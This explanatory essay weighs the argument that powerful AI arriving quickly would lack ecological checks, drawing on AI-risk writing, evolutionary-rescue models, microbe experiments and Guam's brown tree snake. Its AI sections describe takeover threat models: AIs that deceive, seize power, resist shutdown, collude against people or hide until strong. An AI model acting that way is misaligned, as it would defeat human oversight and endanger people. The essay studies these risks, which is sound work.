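# Powerful AI that arrives quickly, without coevolution or ecological checks

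## What the argument claims

The argument from missing ecological checks is one of several arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Living species evolved slowly, among competitors, predators and parasites that were also changing and that limited what any one species could do. An AI that went from weak to powerful in a few years would have no such checks, so there might be nothing outside it that could restrain it, whatever it valued.

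The stoat, a small hunting mammal of the weasel family, shows how much a predator's effect depends on the species around it. In Europe it eats voles, rabbits and birds whose ancestors evaded stoats for thousands of years, and foxes and owls hunt it in turn. In the 1880s settlers took stoats to New Zealand to kill rabbits. The stoats had the same appetites there, but the local birds had evolved with almost no land mammals except bats. Many nested on the ground and some could not fly. Stoats and rats have been killing them ever since. Aeon's *Ecology’s war on ‘invasive’ species isn’t science* describes New Zealand's national programme to eliminate the introduced mammals that endanger native species by 2050.

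Biologists call what happened in Europe coevolution, which means that two or more species evolve in response to one another over many generations. In *Sapiens*, the historian Harari (2023) gives the example of gazelles evolving to run faster as lions became deadlier. An ecological check is anything outside a species that limits its spread or effect, such as a competitor, predator, parasite or defence that its prey has evolved. Foxes that eat stoats are a check on stoats, and the gazelle's speed is a check on lions. Naivety is failure to recognise or respond well to a predator or competitor with which a species shares no history. A bird that sits still while a stoat walks up to its nest is naive in this sense, even if it is clever in other ways. An introduced species is one that people have brought to a place where it did not evolve, and ecologists call it invasive if it spreads and does harm.

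### The steps

In order, the argument goes like this:

1. Checks from other species limited what any one evolved species could do.
2. Those checks depended on slow arrival and shared history.
3. Powerful AI will arrive within years.
4. It will have no comparable peers.
5. So its values, good or bad, could reshape everything at once.

Steps 3 and 4 rule out different kinds of restraint. People, governments and firms might learn to contain a powerful AI if they had enough time, but under step 3 they don't. Other AIs might contain it without delay, since they could change as fast as it does, but under step 4 there are none. The conclusion depends on both steps. Five rival AIs might block one another even if they became powerful within months. If there were only one AI but it took forty years to grow strong, people would have a chance to develop laws and defences.

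In the phrase "within years", the date matters less than how long AI takes to go from weak to powerful compared with how long everyone else needs to respond. Flightless birds cannot evolve a defence in five years, but people can respond without evolving, since they can patch software in a day and sometimes pass a law in a month. Step 2 is about natural selection, so applying it to human society requires a further assumption, that human learning and institution-building would also be too slow. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

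Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Harari states the first two steps, but about humans rather than AI. He writes that lions and sharks reached the top of the food chain over millions of years, which gave ecosystems time to develop checks on them. Humans got there within the last 100,000 years, too quickly for other species to adjust. This is popular history, and his gazelle example illustrates the idea more than it supports it. But the claim is about the past, so researchers can test it against the fossil record.

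### Why the argument does not depend on evolved minds being good

The argument's steps do not include the claim that evolution produces kind or wise creatures. Some critics of AI-risk arguments think evolution does the reverse. The online essay *The Selfish Machine*, which shares its title with an academic paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, describes natural selection as brutally competitive and likely to produce selfish, aggressive animals. On that view, a machine that never went through natural selection might well be gentler than we are.

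Someone can accept all of this and still hold the five-step argument. Male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) cites an estimate that these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. No one would want lions' priorities to govern the world, and they never did, because gazelles got faster and other lions fought back. Among humans, too, other people have been the usual obstacle to a would-be tyrant. Hendrycks uses the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for weaker individuals banding together against a bully, with weapons making up for differences in size.

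So the claim is about containment. Evolved minds made mistakes and wanted bad things, and the damage stopped somewhere. An AI with mostly good values and one serious error might do more harm than a thoroughly nasty creature with rivals, if nothing outside it ever pushed back on the error. (Harari does add a claim about temperament, that our hasty rise left us anxious and therefore crueller. The argument can do without it.)

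### Bargains, dependence and the balance of power

Among AI researchers, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues come closest to this form of the argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They ask whether people could strike a lasting bargain with an AI that tries to preserve itself. In their view, bargains between human groups and cooperation between some species generally work because both sides gain or because neither can be sure of winning a fight. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that an attack might bring its own destruction. That reason disappears if one of them finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. Bengio and colleagues expect a deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI has the means to take over.

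They compare powerful AI to an invasive species. A niche is, roughly, the way a species makes its living, and AI companies are building systems to do what people do, which puts the systems in our niche. When an invader with large advantages competes with a native species for the same niche, the native ends up with a diminished role, if it survives at all. They think the comparison with predator and prey does not fit, because predators and prey have different niches and because a predator needs its prey and so cannot hunt it to extinction. The second reason holds only for a predator with nothing else to eat, since a stoat that wipes out one kind of bird can live on mice.

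The comparison with invasive species is loose. Stoats harm New Zealand's birds by eating them, whereas AI would compete with people for work. Predation and competition are different threats, and ecologists can count how often each ends in extinction. A job is also not quite a niche. An animal that loses its niche loses its food, but a person who loses a job to software loses an income, which a government can replace as long as people still control the government. Whether they do depends on the balance of power, which I think is the stronger half of Bengio and colleagues' argument.

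An older hope is that AI's dependence on people could protect them even if AI is stronger. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because their existence depended on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. AI systems in the model belong to lineages whose members share the same trained parameters and computing infrastructure, so one failure can disable many of them at once. People then choose which to restore. Each AI either helps people, which slows its own copying, or devotes all its resources to copying itself. If people restore the helpful ones first, a lineage with some helpers recovers better from failures and in the long run outgrows a lineage with none.

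The insurance fails once AI lineages can repair themselves well enough, relative to what humans can supply. Selection then favours no helpfulness at all, even if people identify the helpful systems perfectly. The same happens if people are too bad at telling helpful systems from the rest. Telling them apart takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people have a reason to leave the job to others. Lo and Zhao find one protection that holds under their assumptions. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population weakens AI too, and AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. But the insurance works through selection among competing lineages over many generations, so it would not apply to a single system that became self-sufficient in a few months.

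### An invader with many rivals

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also compares AI to an invasive species, but his argument is different. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will keep whichever systems help them win, and that this will favour AIs that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off.

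*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, makes the same comparison through a thought experiment about a new human species. Its members do not die of old age, can produce adult offspring instantly for a few thousand dollars, and get 30% faster at thinking and acting each year. At that rate, their speed doubles in a little over two and a half years and rises almost fourteenfold in ten. It seems clear enough that such a species would eventually have more say over the future than we would. Its advantage would come from compounding growth that everyone could see, so it would not have to take anyone by surprise.

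Both works are in tension with step 4, because they describe an ecosystem of competing AIs. Hendrycks also doubts that a single system will become enormously powerful almost overnight, though forecasters are divided on this. He expects many AIs because users want specialised ones, several can work in parallel, and varied groups tend to make better decisions than one expert. In his account the danger comes from competition between AIs, whereas in the five-step argument it comes from the absence of competition. He therefore supports the conclusion that AI could displace people but rejects one of the argument's steps.

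He even proposes using rival AIs as a check. In what he calls an AI Leviathan, many AIs would cooperate, with human help, to stop any one of them from seizing control. This fails, he notes, if one agent is stronger than the rest combined, and that gives step 4 a more exact form. Write *p*₁ for the power of the strongest AI and *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on for the others. A coalition can restrain the leader only if

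*p*₂ + *p*₃ + … > *p*₁

Even if one AI were more powerful than any other, the others together could still be strong enough to stop it. Hendrycks worries that power among AIs may be as unequal as wealth is among people, and gives the example of eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of humanity. Comparing the leader's power with the combined power of the other AIs also leaves out whose side they are on. AIs strong enough to stop the leader could join it against us instead.

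Unlike New Zealand's birds, which had no control over which stoats bred, people can for now choose which AI systems get copied. Biologists and philosophers debate how much this control matters. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry likens this to his own contrast between domestication and blind evolution, and says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *The Selfish Machine*, his paper with Friederich, accepts that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger.

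The two camps mostly differ over how close that danger is. Boudry thinks his opponents exaggerate how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full certainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. An announcement of their work by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary calls for absolute, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Hendrycks would doubt that anyone can keep such control, since a company that accepts worse performance to breed for safety loses customers to one that doesn't. The comparison had reached the general press by September 2026. In TIME, Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, applied it to the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

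### How this differs from "the smarter species wins"

A simpler argument often uses the same animal comparisons. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* says that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities, that AI will surpass those abilities, and that humans will therefore lose control of the future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this worry "the gorilla problem", because the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, their more intelligent relatives. This version does not depend on how quickly AI arrives or whether it shares a history with humans.

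The two arguments differ in which cases they can explain. *Tamarix* shrubs and *Arundo* reeds, two of Aeon's examples, choke American waterways although they have no brains. A theory about newcomers and missing checks can explain this, while a theory about intelligence cannot. AI Impacts similarly notes that elephants are far more intelligent than moths, yet it is hard to say in what sense elephants dominate moths. On Harari's account, early humans had large brains and tools for some two million years but stayed in the middle of the food chain, cracking bones for marrow after the lions and hyenas had finished. That level of intelligence was evidently not enough for dominance. The delay might mean that slow-rising humans were under ecological checks the whole time, or it might equally mean that power came from accumulated culture and not from individual brains, which is another objection that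 AI Impacts records.

If the danger comes from AI arriving suddenly and without peers, a slower transition, or several developers with similar abilities, would itself reduce it. Slowing AI down would only postpone the outcome if superior intelligence determines it. Both arguments could be right, and a system much more intelligent than people might overcome any check they had time to build.

### The case for gradual arrival

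Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion essay from November 2023, draws nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. Its main example is multicellular life. For most of Earth's history, life was mainly single-celled, partly because oxygen was too scarce for large bodies. Whales and redwoods did not appear as soon as oxygen rose, because cells first needed ways to stick together, signal to one another and regulate their genes, and these evolved gradually. The essay predicts that AI will also advance gradually and combine with what already exists, for instance in a company with a human owner and machine-run operations.

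It adds that new niches need not abolish old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of animals, and some now live inside them. Humans might likewise keep a place, since machines don't need oxygen or food. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg think people and AI systems might eventually merge into one unit that evolves as a whole, much as two microbes once fused into the ancestor of complex cells. The institute calls the idea speculative.

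This counts only partly against the five steps, because incremental change is compatible with sudden arrival. The stoat evolved by tiny steps and still reached New Zealand all at once. Many small steps can also take little time if each one is quick. Hendrycks points out that selection depends on generations rather than years, and that AI generations could be very short. The essay does undermine the picture of a finished AI arriving in an unprepared world. If AI spreads through companies and governments over many versions, people meet weak versions before strong ones and can lose some of their naivety.

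The essay disagrees more directly with Bengio and colleagues about niches. Bacteria kept their niches because animals mostly occupied different ones. If developers are aiming AI at human work, as Bengio and colleagues say, the bacteria are a poor guide to our prospects. The essay partly concedes this. It imagines two AI-run states, one devoted to its human population's comfort and the other to resources and technology, and expects the second to grow stronger and perhaps dispense with its humans. It places the immediate threat in hybrids of people and machines, because people want to dominate even if machines don't. It also warns that early events may matter for a very long time, just as the animal groups that survived the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, shaped much of later life.

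### What evidence could test each step

Fossils are the most direct evidence on step 1. If a species arose slowly, among others that were also evolving, and still transformed the planet, then ecological checks were weaker than assumed in the argument. Researchers can test step 2 by changing an environment quickly or slowly, in a model or a laboratory, and seeing which populations adapt before they die out. Field ecologists can compare introduced species whose prey has never faced a similar predator with those whose prey has. They also need to count the introduced species that did little harm, because a list of only disasters would make any arrival look dangerous and because, according to Aeon's essay, some introduced species are part of a healthy response to a changing planet.

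For step 3, the useful figures are how fast AI abilities grow and how fast people adjust to them, in the same units if possible. Assessing step 4 requires measuring how far the leading developer is ahead of the next, and testing whether AI systems restrain one another, ignore one another or collude when they meet. Ecological theory may also help. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Their usefulness depends on whether AI systems spread and compete as the models assume, which only observations of AI systems can settle.

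## Models and laboratory tests of sudden change

Stoats arrived in New Zealand suddenly, and the birds there had no history with them. From the islands' record alone, we cannot separate the effects of speed, naivety, and whatever else is peculiar about remote islands. Biologists can separate these effects in microbes. They can start dozens of identical populations, worsen conditions quickly for some and slowly for others, and count the survivors. Only the speed varies, so if far more populations survive the slow change, speed made the difference. To test the effect of shared history, biologists keep the ancestors in a freezer and later compare them with their descendants. Bacteria can go through 440 generations in eight weeks.

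### The race to adapt

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a declining population avoids extinction by adapting. Suppose a poison or a new enemy pushes deaths above births. The ordinary members dwindle, but occasionally a mutant appears that can cope. The population dies out unless the mutant's descendants multiply in time, in which case it recovers and a graph of its size over time is U-shaped.

Four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the odds:

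- *N* is the size of the population when the trouble starts.
- *r* is the fraction by which the ordinary members decline each generation.
- *u* is the chance that an individual carries a new helpful mutation.
- *p* is the chance that one mutant's descendants take hold, instead of dying out by bad luck while there are only a few of them.

The ordinary members number *N* in the first generation, *N*(1 − *r*) in the next, and so on, and the whole series adds up to *N*/*r*. That many individuals produce about *N*·*u*/*r* helpful mutants, of which *N*·*u*·*p*/*r* take hold on average. When rare, independent events happen *m* times on average, the chance that none happens is e^(−*m*). So the chance of rescue is about

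1 − exp(−*N*·*u*·*p*/*r*)

In a population of a million with a one-in-a-million mutation and *p* = 0.1, the chance of rescue is about 63% if the ordinary members decline by 10% a generation (*r* = 0.1), because on average ten mutants appear and one of them takes hold. The chance drops to about 10% if the ordinary members leave no survivors after the first generation (*r* = 1), because only one mutant appears on average. A steeper decline makes rescue less likely because fewer ordinary members remain to produce mutants.

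Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, use the same count of mutants but let *p* vary with *r*. If the mutation adds *s* to its carrier's growth, the mutants grow at *s* − *r*, and each takes hold with a chance of about 2(*s* − *r*) when that difference is small. In the example, *p* = 0.1 at *r* = 0.1 means that *s* is 0.15. If the decline steepens to *r* = 0.14, the chance of rescue would be 51% with *p* held at 0.1, but *p* falls to 0.02 and the chance to 13%. At *r* = 0.15 or more, this mutation cannot rescue the population. Holding *p* constant is right only for a mutation that protects its carriers equally well in mild and harsh conditions, such as one that gives complete resistance to a poison. For other mutations, it understates the harm from a steeper decline.

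A harsher shock can also favor rescue. Uecker, Osmond and colleagues point out in *Modeling evolutionary rescue* that it removes the mutants' competitors, which makes it easier for any mutant that arises to spread. A harsher shock makes rescue less likely in the simplest models, but not in every case.

So far every helpful mutant has been a new one. Some may already be present when the shock comes, and their number does not depend on how steeply the population then falls. Orr and Unckless show that rescue is more likely to come from these existing variants than from new mutations when their initial frequency is greater than *u*/*r*. The steeper the decline, the lower that threshold. Adding just 20 suitable individuals to the million in the example changes the odds a great deal:

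| Chance of rescue | Decline of 10% a generation | No ordinary survivors after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| No helpful variants at the start | 63% | 10% |
| 20 helpful variants at the start | 95% | 88% |

The speed of the decline is decisive when a population has no variants in reserve, but it hardly matters when a few members already happen to have the right traits. Even a population that is naive as a whole can then survive a sudden shock.

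Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, tested the effects of population size and genetic variety. They grew bacteria in small and large wells and added streptomycin, an antibiotic, at doses lethal to nearly every cell. Only 3 of the 47 small populations survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones, which had 7.5 times the volume. The formula fits these results reasonably well. Survival of 3 in 47 implies that *N*·*u*·*p*/*r* was about 0.066 in the small wells. Multiplying by 7.5 gives an expected survival of 39% in the large wells. The observed figure was 52%, but with only three small survivors to calibrate on, chance could easily account for the gap. In a separate experiment, 60 to 80% of genetically mixed populations recovered, compared with 40% of single-clone populations. A fourfold difference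 in dose had no significant effect on survival, so variety mattered more than dose in this case.

A population is much less likely to survive if it needs several adaptations at once. Doctors exploit this when they treat HIV, tuberculosis and malaria with more than one drug. Suppose survival in the example required two independent one-in-a-million mutations in the same individual. The chance of both arising together would be one in a trillion, and the chance of rescue at *r* = 0.1 would fall from 63% to about one in a million. Real populations can do better by acquiring the mutations one after the other, and Uecker and colleagues caution that it isn't clear whether combining drugs always beats using one. This is the closest that rescue theory comes to the argument's fifth step, in which a newcomer reshapes everything at once, because a population that could adapt to any one of the changes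 may not survive all of them together.

### Keeping up with a moving target

In the formula, the environment changes once and then stays the same. The number *r* measures how much the change harms the population, not how quickly it happened. Comparing fast and slow change requires a different kind of model, in which conditions keep shifting and the population has to keep adapting.

In a simple model, a lake warms by *k* degrees each generation. Each fish in it does best at a particular temperature, which varies slightly between fish and is partly inherited. As the lake warms, the average fish is suited to slightly colder water than it lives in, and this difference is called the lag, *d*. A larger lag slows population growth, but it also strengthens selection for fish that do best in warmer water. Eventually the lag settles at the size where the fish evolve as fast as the lake warms. The population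 survives if births still exceed deaths at that lag.

A few lines of algebra turn this into a speed limit. Let *g* be the growth rate of perfectly suited fish, *V* the breadth of temperatures they tolerate, and *G* the amount of heritable variation. In the simplest version of the model the lag reduces growth to *g* − *d*²/(2*V*), and selection shifts the average by *G*·*d*/*V* per generation. Setting that shift equal to *k* gives a lag of *k*·*V*/*G*. Growth at that lag stays above zero only if

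*k* < *G* · √(2*g*/*V*)

With *G* = 0.5, *V* = 20 and *g* = 0.1, the limit is 0.05 degrees per generation. If the water warms by 0.04 degrees per generation, the lag settles at 1.6 degrees and the population can still grow. At 0.06 degrees, the lag grows toward 2.4 degrees, and the population starts to shrink and eventually dies out. More heritable variation or faster breeding raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Because the limit is per generation, a species that breeds every year can follow warming twenty times faster than one with the same genetics that breeds every twenty years.

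Real limits to adaptation may be more severe than the one in the lake, where selection strengthens as the lag grows and gives the fish some chance to catch up. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) describes models in which selection does not keep pace with the lag. These models have tipping points, beyond which the lag keeps growing until the population dies out. A population close to such a point might look as though it was keeping up.

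Chevin and Bridle also report that new mutations can rescue a population only within a fairly narrow range of stress, since a population would survive milder stress without them and die out under harsher stress even with them. Slowing a change therefore saves only populations that can adapt to the slower change but could not have adapted to the faster one. But Uecker and colleagues cite a model of a habitat divided into separate patches, in which slowing the change can cause extinction.

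### Bacteria under rising doses

Experimenters noticed that speed matters long before anyone wrote these models. In work published in 1887, Dallinger had to raise the temperature slowly enough to keep populations of single-celled organisms from dying out. Uecker and colleagues count this work among the earliest experiments on evolution, and list eleven later studies, on microbes ranging from viruses to algae, in which populations survived better or longer when the change was slower or smaller.

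In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) exposed the gut bacterium *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin, increasing the drug suddenly for some populations and more gradually for others. Survival depended on the slower increase. Bacteria that survived a sudden increase also grew more slowly afterwards than bacteria that had adapted step by step.

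Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, show in more detail where the limit lies. They grew *E. coli* in three antibiotics, each day moving a sample of each population into fresh medium with a higher dose. The dose rose by 25%, 50% or 100% a day, with eight populations per drug on each schedule. On the fourth day, all the schedules reached the dose that stops normal *E. coli* from growing. The doses then diverged quickly, because ten more daily increases multiply a dose by about 9, 58 or 1,024.

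A fair comparison has to measure survival at the same dose, because the faster schedules ended at higher doses. Jahn and colleagues used the clinical breakpoint, the concentration above which doctors class a germ as resistant. The doubling schedule reached it on day 7, the 50% schedule on day 9, and the 25% schedule near the end of the two-week experiment. Only 4 of the 24 populations whose dose doubled daily survived to that concentration, compared with all 48 of the others. The populations on the 50% schedule then died as well, because the dose kept rising.

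Another set of populations shows why. Each day, Jahn and colleagues offered these bacteria a range of ten doses and carried forward the cells growing in the strongest dose that still allowed growth. This gave a running measure of how much drug *E. coli* could tolerate if it adapted as fast as it could. Whenever the dose on a fixed schedule exceeded the highest level that any of these populations had reached, every population on that schedule went extinct. The bacteria therefore had a speed limit like the one in the lake model, and it differed from drug to drug.

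Slow change led the bacteria to much the same solution as fast change. Among the genes that mutated in more than one strain, nearly nine in ten of those that mutated in the fast-adapting populations also mutated in the populations on fixed schedules. The slow schedules gave the bacteria more time and left them in better condition, with strains from the 25% schedule growing faster than strains that had adapted at full speed.

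In at least one experiment, gradual change did harm. Uecker and colleagues describe work by Guzella and others in which some members of a population could already withstand high stress. When conditions deteriorated slowly, those members disappeared before the stress was high enough to give them an advantage. A sudden change would have favoured them while they were still present. This fits the table above, because gradual change helps a population that has not yet evolved a defence but can cause it to lose one it already has.

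### Does living together keep newcomers out?

The other half of the argument's second step is about shared history. Microbiologists have a version of this idea called the community monopolization hypothesis, which says that species that arrive early adapt to use the available resources efficiently, leaving little for later arrivals. Three groups have tested it by letting microbes evolve together and then introducing one that had not evolved with them, and their results did not all agree.

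Piccardi, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *Microbial invasion of a toxic medium is facilitated by a resident community*, tried to introduce four species of bacteria, one at a time, into metalworking fluid, an industrial liquid containing compounds meant to kill microbes. Only one of the newcomers could grow in the fluid alone, but three could grow when four species that already live in it were present. These residents helped, perhaps by breaking down the poisons or releasing food, though Piccardi and colleagues do not know which. When they added amino acids to make the fluid less hostile, three newcomers could grow alone, and the residents held those three back.

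They then let the residents evolve together for 44 weeks and repeated the test in the original fluid. The same three newcomers still got in, but each reached smaller numbers than it had among the residents' ancestors. The fourth failed both times. Before the 44 weeks, one newcomer had significantly reduced the numbers of two resident species. Afterwards it reduced only one of them, and by less. Later authors have described the evolved community as effectively excluding invaders, which is too strong, because it limited the numbers of three newcomers but did not keep them out.

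In *The strength of interspecies interaction in a microbial community determines its susceptibility* (Muzafar, Nair and colleagues, 2024), shared history had the opposite effect. The researchers grew *E. coli* and *Salmonella* together in ten separate communities for about 440 generations. They introduced an invader to these communities and to their ancestors, as about 1% of the population. The invader was another strain of *E. coli*, which makes a toxin that kills ordinary *E. coli* but does not affect *Salmonella*. Among the ancestors, its advantage over the resident *E. coli* was 0.02 per generation, so the ratio of invaders to residents doubled about every 35 generations. In the evolved communities, the advantage was between 0.06 and 0.16, and the ratio doubled every 4 to 12 generations.

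The cause was the other resident, *Salmonella*. Evolved *Salmonella* competed harder against the resident *E. coli* than its ancestors had, and less hard against the invader, so the resident *E. coli* were losing out to *Salmonella* while the invader's toxin was killing them. The invader did not make more toxin in the evolved communities, and the evolved *E. coli* were no more sensitive to it. They had become much better at resisting the invader one on one, where its advantage fell from 0.24 per generation against the ancestral *E. coli* to between zero and 0.11 against their descendants.

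De Scally and McDonald (2025) report the largest gain in resistance, in *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*. They challenged *E. coli* and baker's yeast that had lived together for 4,000 generations with 12 strains of bacteria, including several that cause disease. After seven days, the evolved pair had excluded 11 of the 12. The ancestral pair, which they could test against only 11 strains, still coexisted with 5. A pair from generation 1,000 coexisted with 4 of 12, so most of the improvement came after that point.

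*E. coli* provided nearly all of that resistance. The evolved *E. coli* alone excluded 9 of the 12 strains, while yeast alone excluded none, even after 4,000 generations. Yeast survived because it had come to live on what *E. coli* left behind. It grew about as well in liquid the bacteria had already used as in fresh liquid, but the invaders grew very poorly in the used liquid. They needed what *E. coli* was eating, so *E. coli* starved them out before they could do the yeast much damage. For example, the pathogen *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* beat evolved yeast when the two were alone, but it vanished when the evolved *E. coli* was there too.

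### Why the results differ

Differences in competition for nutrients may help explain why the three results differ. De Scally and McDonald's invaders competed for food with a resident that had become very good at taking it. In Piccardi and colleagues' fluid, two of the evolved species grew faster in the first days, and the residents were more numerous when the newcomer arrived, which probably left it less food. Muzafar and colleagues suspect that their residents specialised in the same popular nutrients, so they competed more with each other and left other nutrients free for a newcomer. They support this with a mathematical model in which stronger competition between the residents can turn a failed invasion into a successful one. The method of invasion may also matter, since their invader killed its rivals with a toxin, while the newcomers in the other two experiments relied mostly on growth.

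Having many competitors is therefore not enough to contain a newcomer. They have to compete for what the newcomer needs, and fierce competition among themselves can even help it. One-on-one contests were also a poor guide to outcomes in larger groups. Muzafar and colleagues' evolved *E. coli* did better against the invader one-on-one but worse in a community. De Scally and McDonald found that contests between pairs wrongly predicted the outcome of 8 of 36 three-way trials.

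All three experiments share a weakness as tests of shared history. The residents adapted to the liquid as well as to one another, and none of the teams compared them with residents that had evolved apart in the same liquid. De Scally and McDonald's result looks more like one species adapting to its surroundings than two species adapting to live together. If so, it shows that established, well-adapted residents are hard to displace, which is not quite the argument's claim.

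More importantly, the residents in these tests had a history with each other but none with the invader, so the results cannot show whether a species copes better with an enemy it has encountered before. Hoffmann, Hogle and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing that in *Temporal Changes in the Role of Species Sorting and Evolution*. They assembled communities of 24 species of bacteria and added a single-celled predator that eats them. Half of the communities had bacteria whose ancestors had lived with the predator for about 165 generations, and the other half had bacteria with no previous exposure to it. The predators were also either experienced at hunting bacteria or new to it. The researchers followed every combination for 60 days.

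The prey's history had the largest effect on which species became common. The predator's history had an apparent effect only among inexperienced prey; communities that had already evolved with a predator looked much the same whether the new one was skilled or not. This is roughly what one would expect if shared history blunts a predator's impact, but the experienced prey had also spent longer in the laboratory and were more genetically varied. The prey's defences tended to weaken over the 60 days they lived with the predator, and the communities that gained most in growth tended to lose most in defence. If a defence slows growth, a check that depends on it may need constant upkeep.

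### What microbes leave out

Outside the laboratory, several things usually change at once. *Effects of Extreme Climatic Events on Evolutionary Processes* gives this as a reason why findings about rescue are hard to turn into forecasts for wild species, which face complicated food webs, genetic constraints and repeated disturbances. According to Uecker and colleagues, the clearest cases of rescue outside the laboratory are germs, cancers and pests that survive our attempts to wipe them out. People keep careful records of these attempts and repeat them many times.

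Going from bacteria to people is a bigger jump. Unlike bacteria, people can see a threat coming, copy a defence they have only watched someone else use, and agree with their neighbours to stop whoever is causing the threat. In the rescue formula, preparing for a threat is like placing the 20 helpful variants in the population before the shock arrives. This is only an analogy, and the experiments don't measure how much foresight helps.

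Some models include a faster kind of adjustment than natural selection, in which individuals respond to their surroundings within their own lifetimes, as a plant does when it grows taller in shade. Uecker and colleagues report that this flexibility lowers the risk of extinction unless it reduces survival or reproduction too much, and a few models now include cultural adaptation. But Chevin and Bridle describe models of randomly fluctuating environments in which extinction becomes more likely when individuals respond too strongly or too weakly, given how predictable the changes are.

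The invaders in these experiments were also limited. Piccardi and colleagues kept their tests to four weeks, partly to give the newcomers little time to evolve. The bacteria could not study the residents' defences, hide until they were numerous enough to win, or persuade residents to let them in. An AI might do any of these things, and its developers could replace it with a stronger version while people were still adjusting to the previous one.

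## Field studies of introduced species

People have moved thousands of species to places where the native species had not evolved alongside them. Each introduction is an unplanned experiment on the second step of the argument. Unlike the microbe tests, these experiments involve whole food webs, and the native species have often never encountered anything like the introduced one. But nobody assigned the introduced species to places at random, and few people recorded the introductions that failed.

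### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake hunts at night, mostly in trees, and is native to New Guinea and nearby parts of Indonesia, Australia and the Solomon Islands. It reached Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, shortly after the Second World War. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, think it stowed away in war equipment the US Navy had salvaged from the New Guinea area. According to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, there were at most ten founders, and possibly one pregnant female.

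The snake became common around the harbour first and took until about 1970 to reach every part of the island. The far north is 35 kilometres from the harbour, so the snake spread by less than two kilometres a year. Residents of the northern tip became aware of snakes only around 1982, although a visiting specialist had caught one there in 1968.

Guam's birds disappeared first in the south and then in the north. By early 1998 only three of the island's 13 native forest bird species remained: about 50 starlings in a built-up area, one colony of swiftlets, and fewer than 20 crows. Fritts and Rodda attribute nine of the ten losses to the snake, one of them tentatively. In *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003), Wiles, Bart and colleagues found that snakes had severely affected 22 of the 25 resident bird species, including 17 of the 18 natives. Declines of 90% or more took an average of 8.9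 years along three survey roads, but only 1.6 years at a single 100-hectare forest site. The snake took decades to cross the island, but once it was abundant in a particular wood, the birds there had only a breeding season or two to adapt.

Guam had other problems in those years. Bombardment in 1944 destroyed about 80% of its buildings, more than 200,000 soldiers arrived, and people sprayed DDT for decades afterwards. Fritts and Rodda could make only a rough comparison with the neighbouring islands of Saipan, Tinian and Rota, which do not have the snake. One ground-living gecko declined on Guam but also vanished from Saipan and Tinian, so they do not attribute its decline to the snake. An introduced shrew is the more likely cause, because it had reached Guam, Saipan and Tinian but not Rota, where the gecko survived. The loss of birds, however, spread across Guam as the snakes did.

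Nothing stopped the snake, partly because its prey had no defence. The only other snake on Guam was a small burrowing one, so the birds had never faced a predator that climbs to nests in the dark. Wiles and colleagues found that the species most likely to survive were those able to nest and roost where snakes were uncommon, such as the swiftlets, which roost in caves. This resembles how a population can be rescued by variants it already had, except that here whole species either had the useful trait or lacked it.

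Other introduced species can remove another check on a predator by keeping it from starving after it has eaten its native prey. On Guam, people had also introduced lizards and other animals that had evolved alongside similar predators, and these stayed numerous enough to feed the snake while it wiped out the birds. Much the same happened on Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand, where a native parakeet had survived for decades alongside introduced cats. *On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators* (Salo, 2009) describes how people then brought in rabbits, the cats multiplied on the extra food, and the parakeet disappeared within about eleven years.

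Lack of shared history was only part of the explanation. Wiles and colleagues found that snakes also severely affected five of the seven non-native bird species. Fritts and Rodda find only "some support" for the coevolution hypothesis. They also point to the supply of other prey, the snake's unusual hunting ability, and weaknesses of the island's ecosystem.

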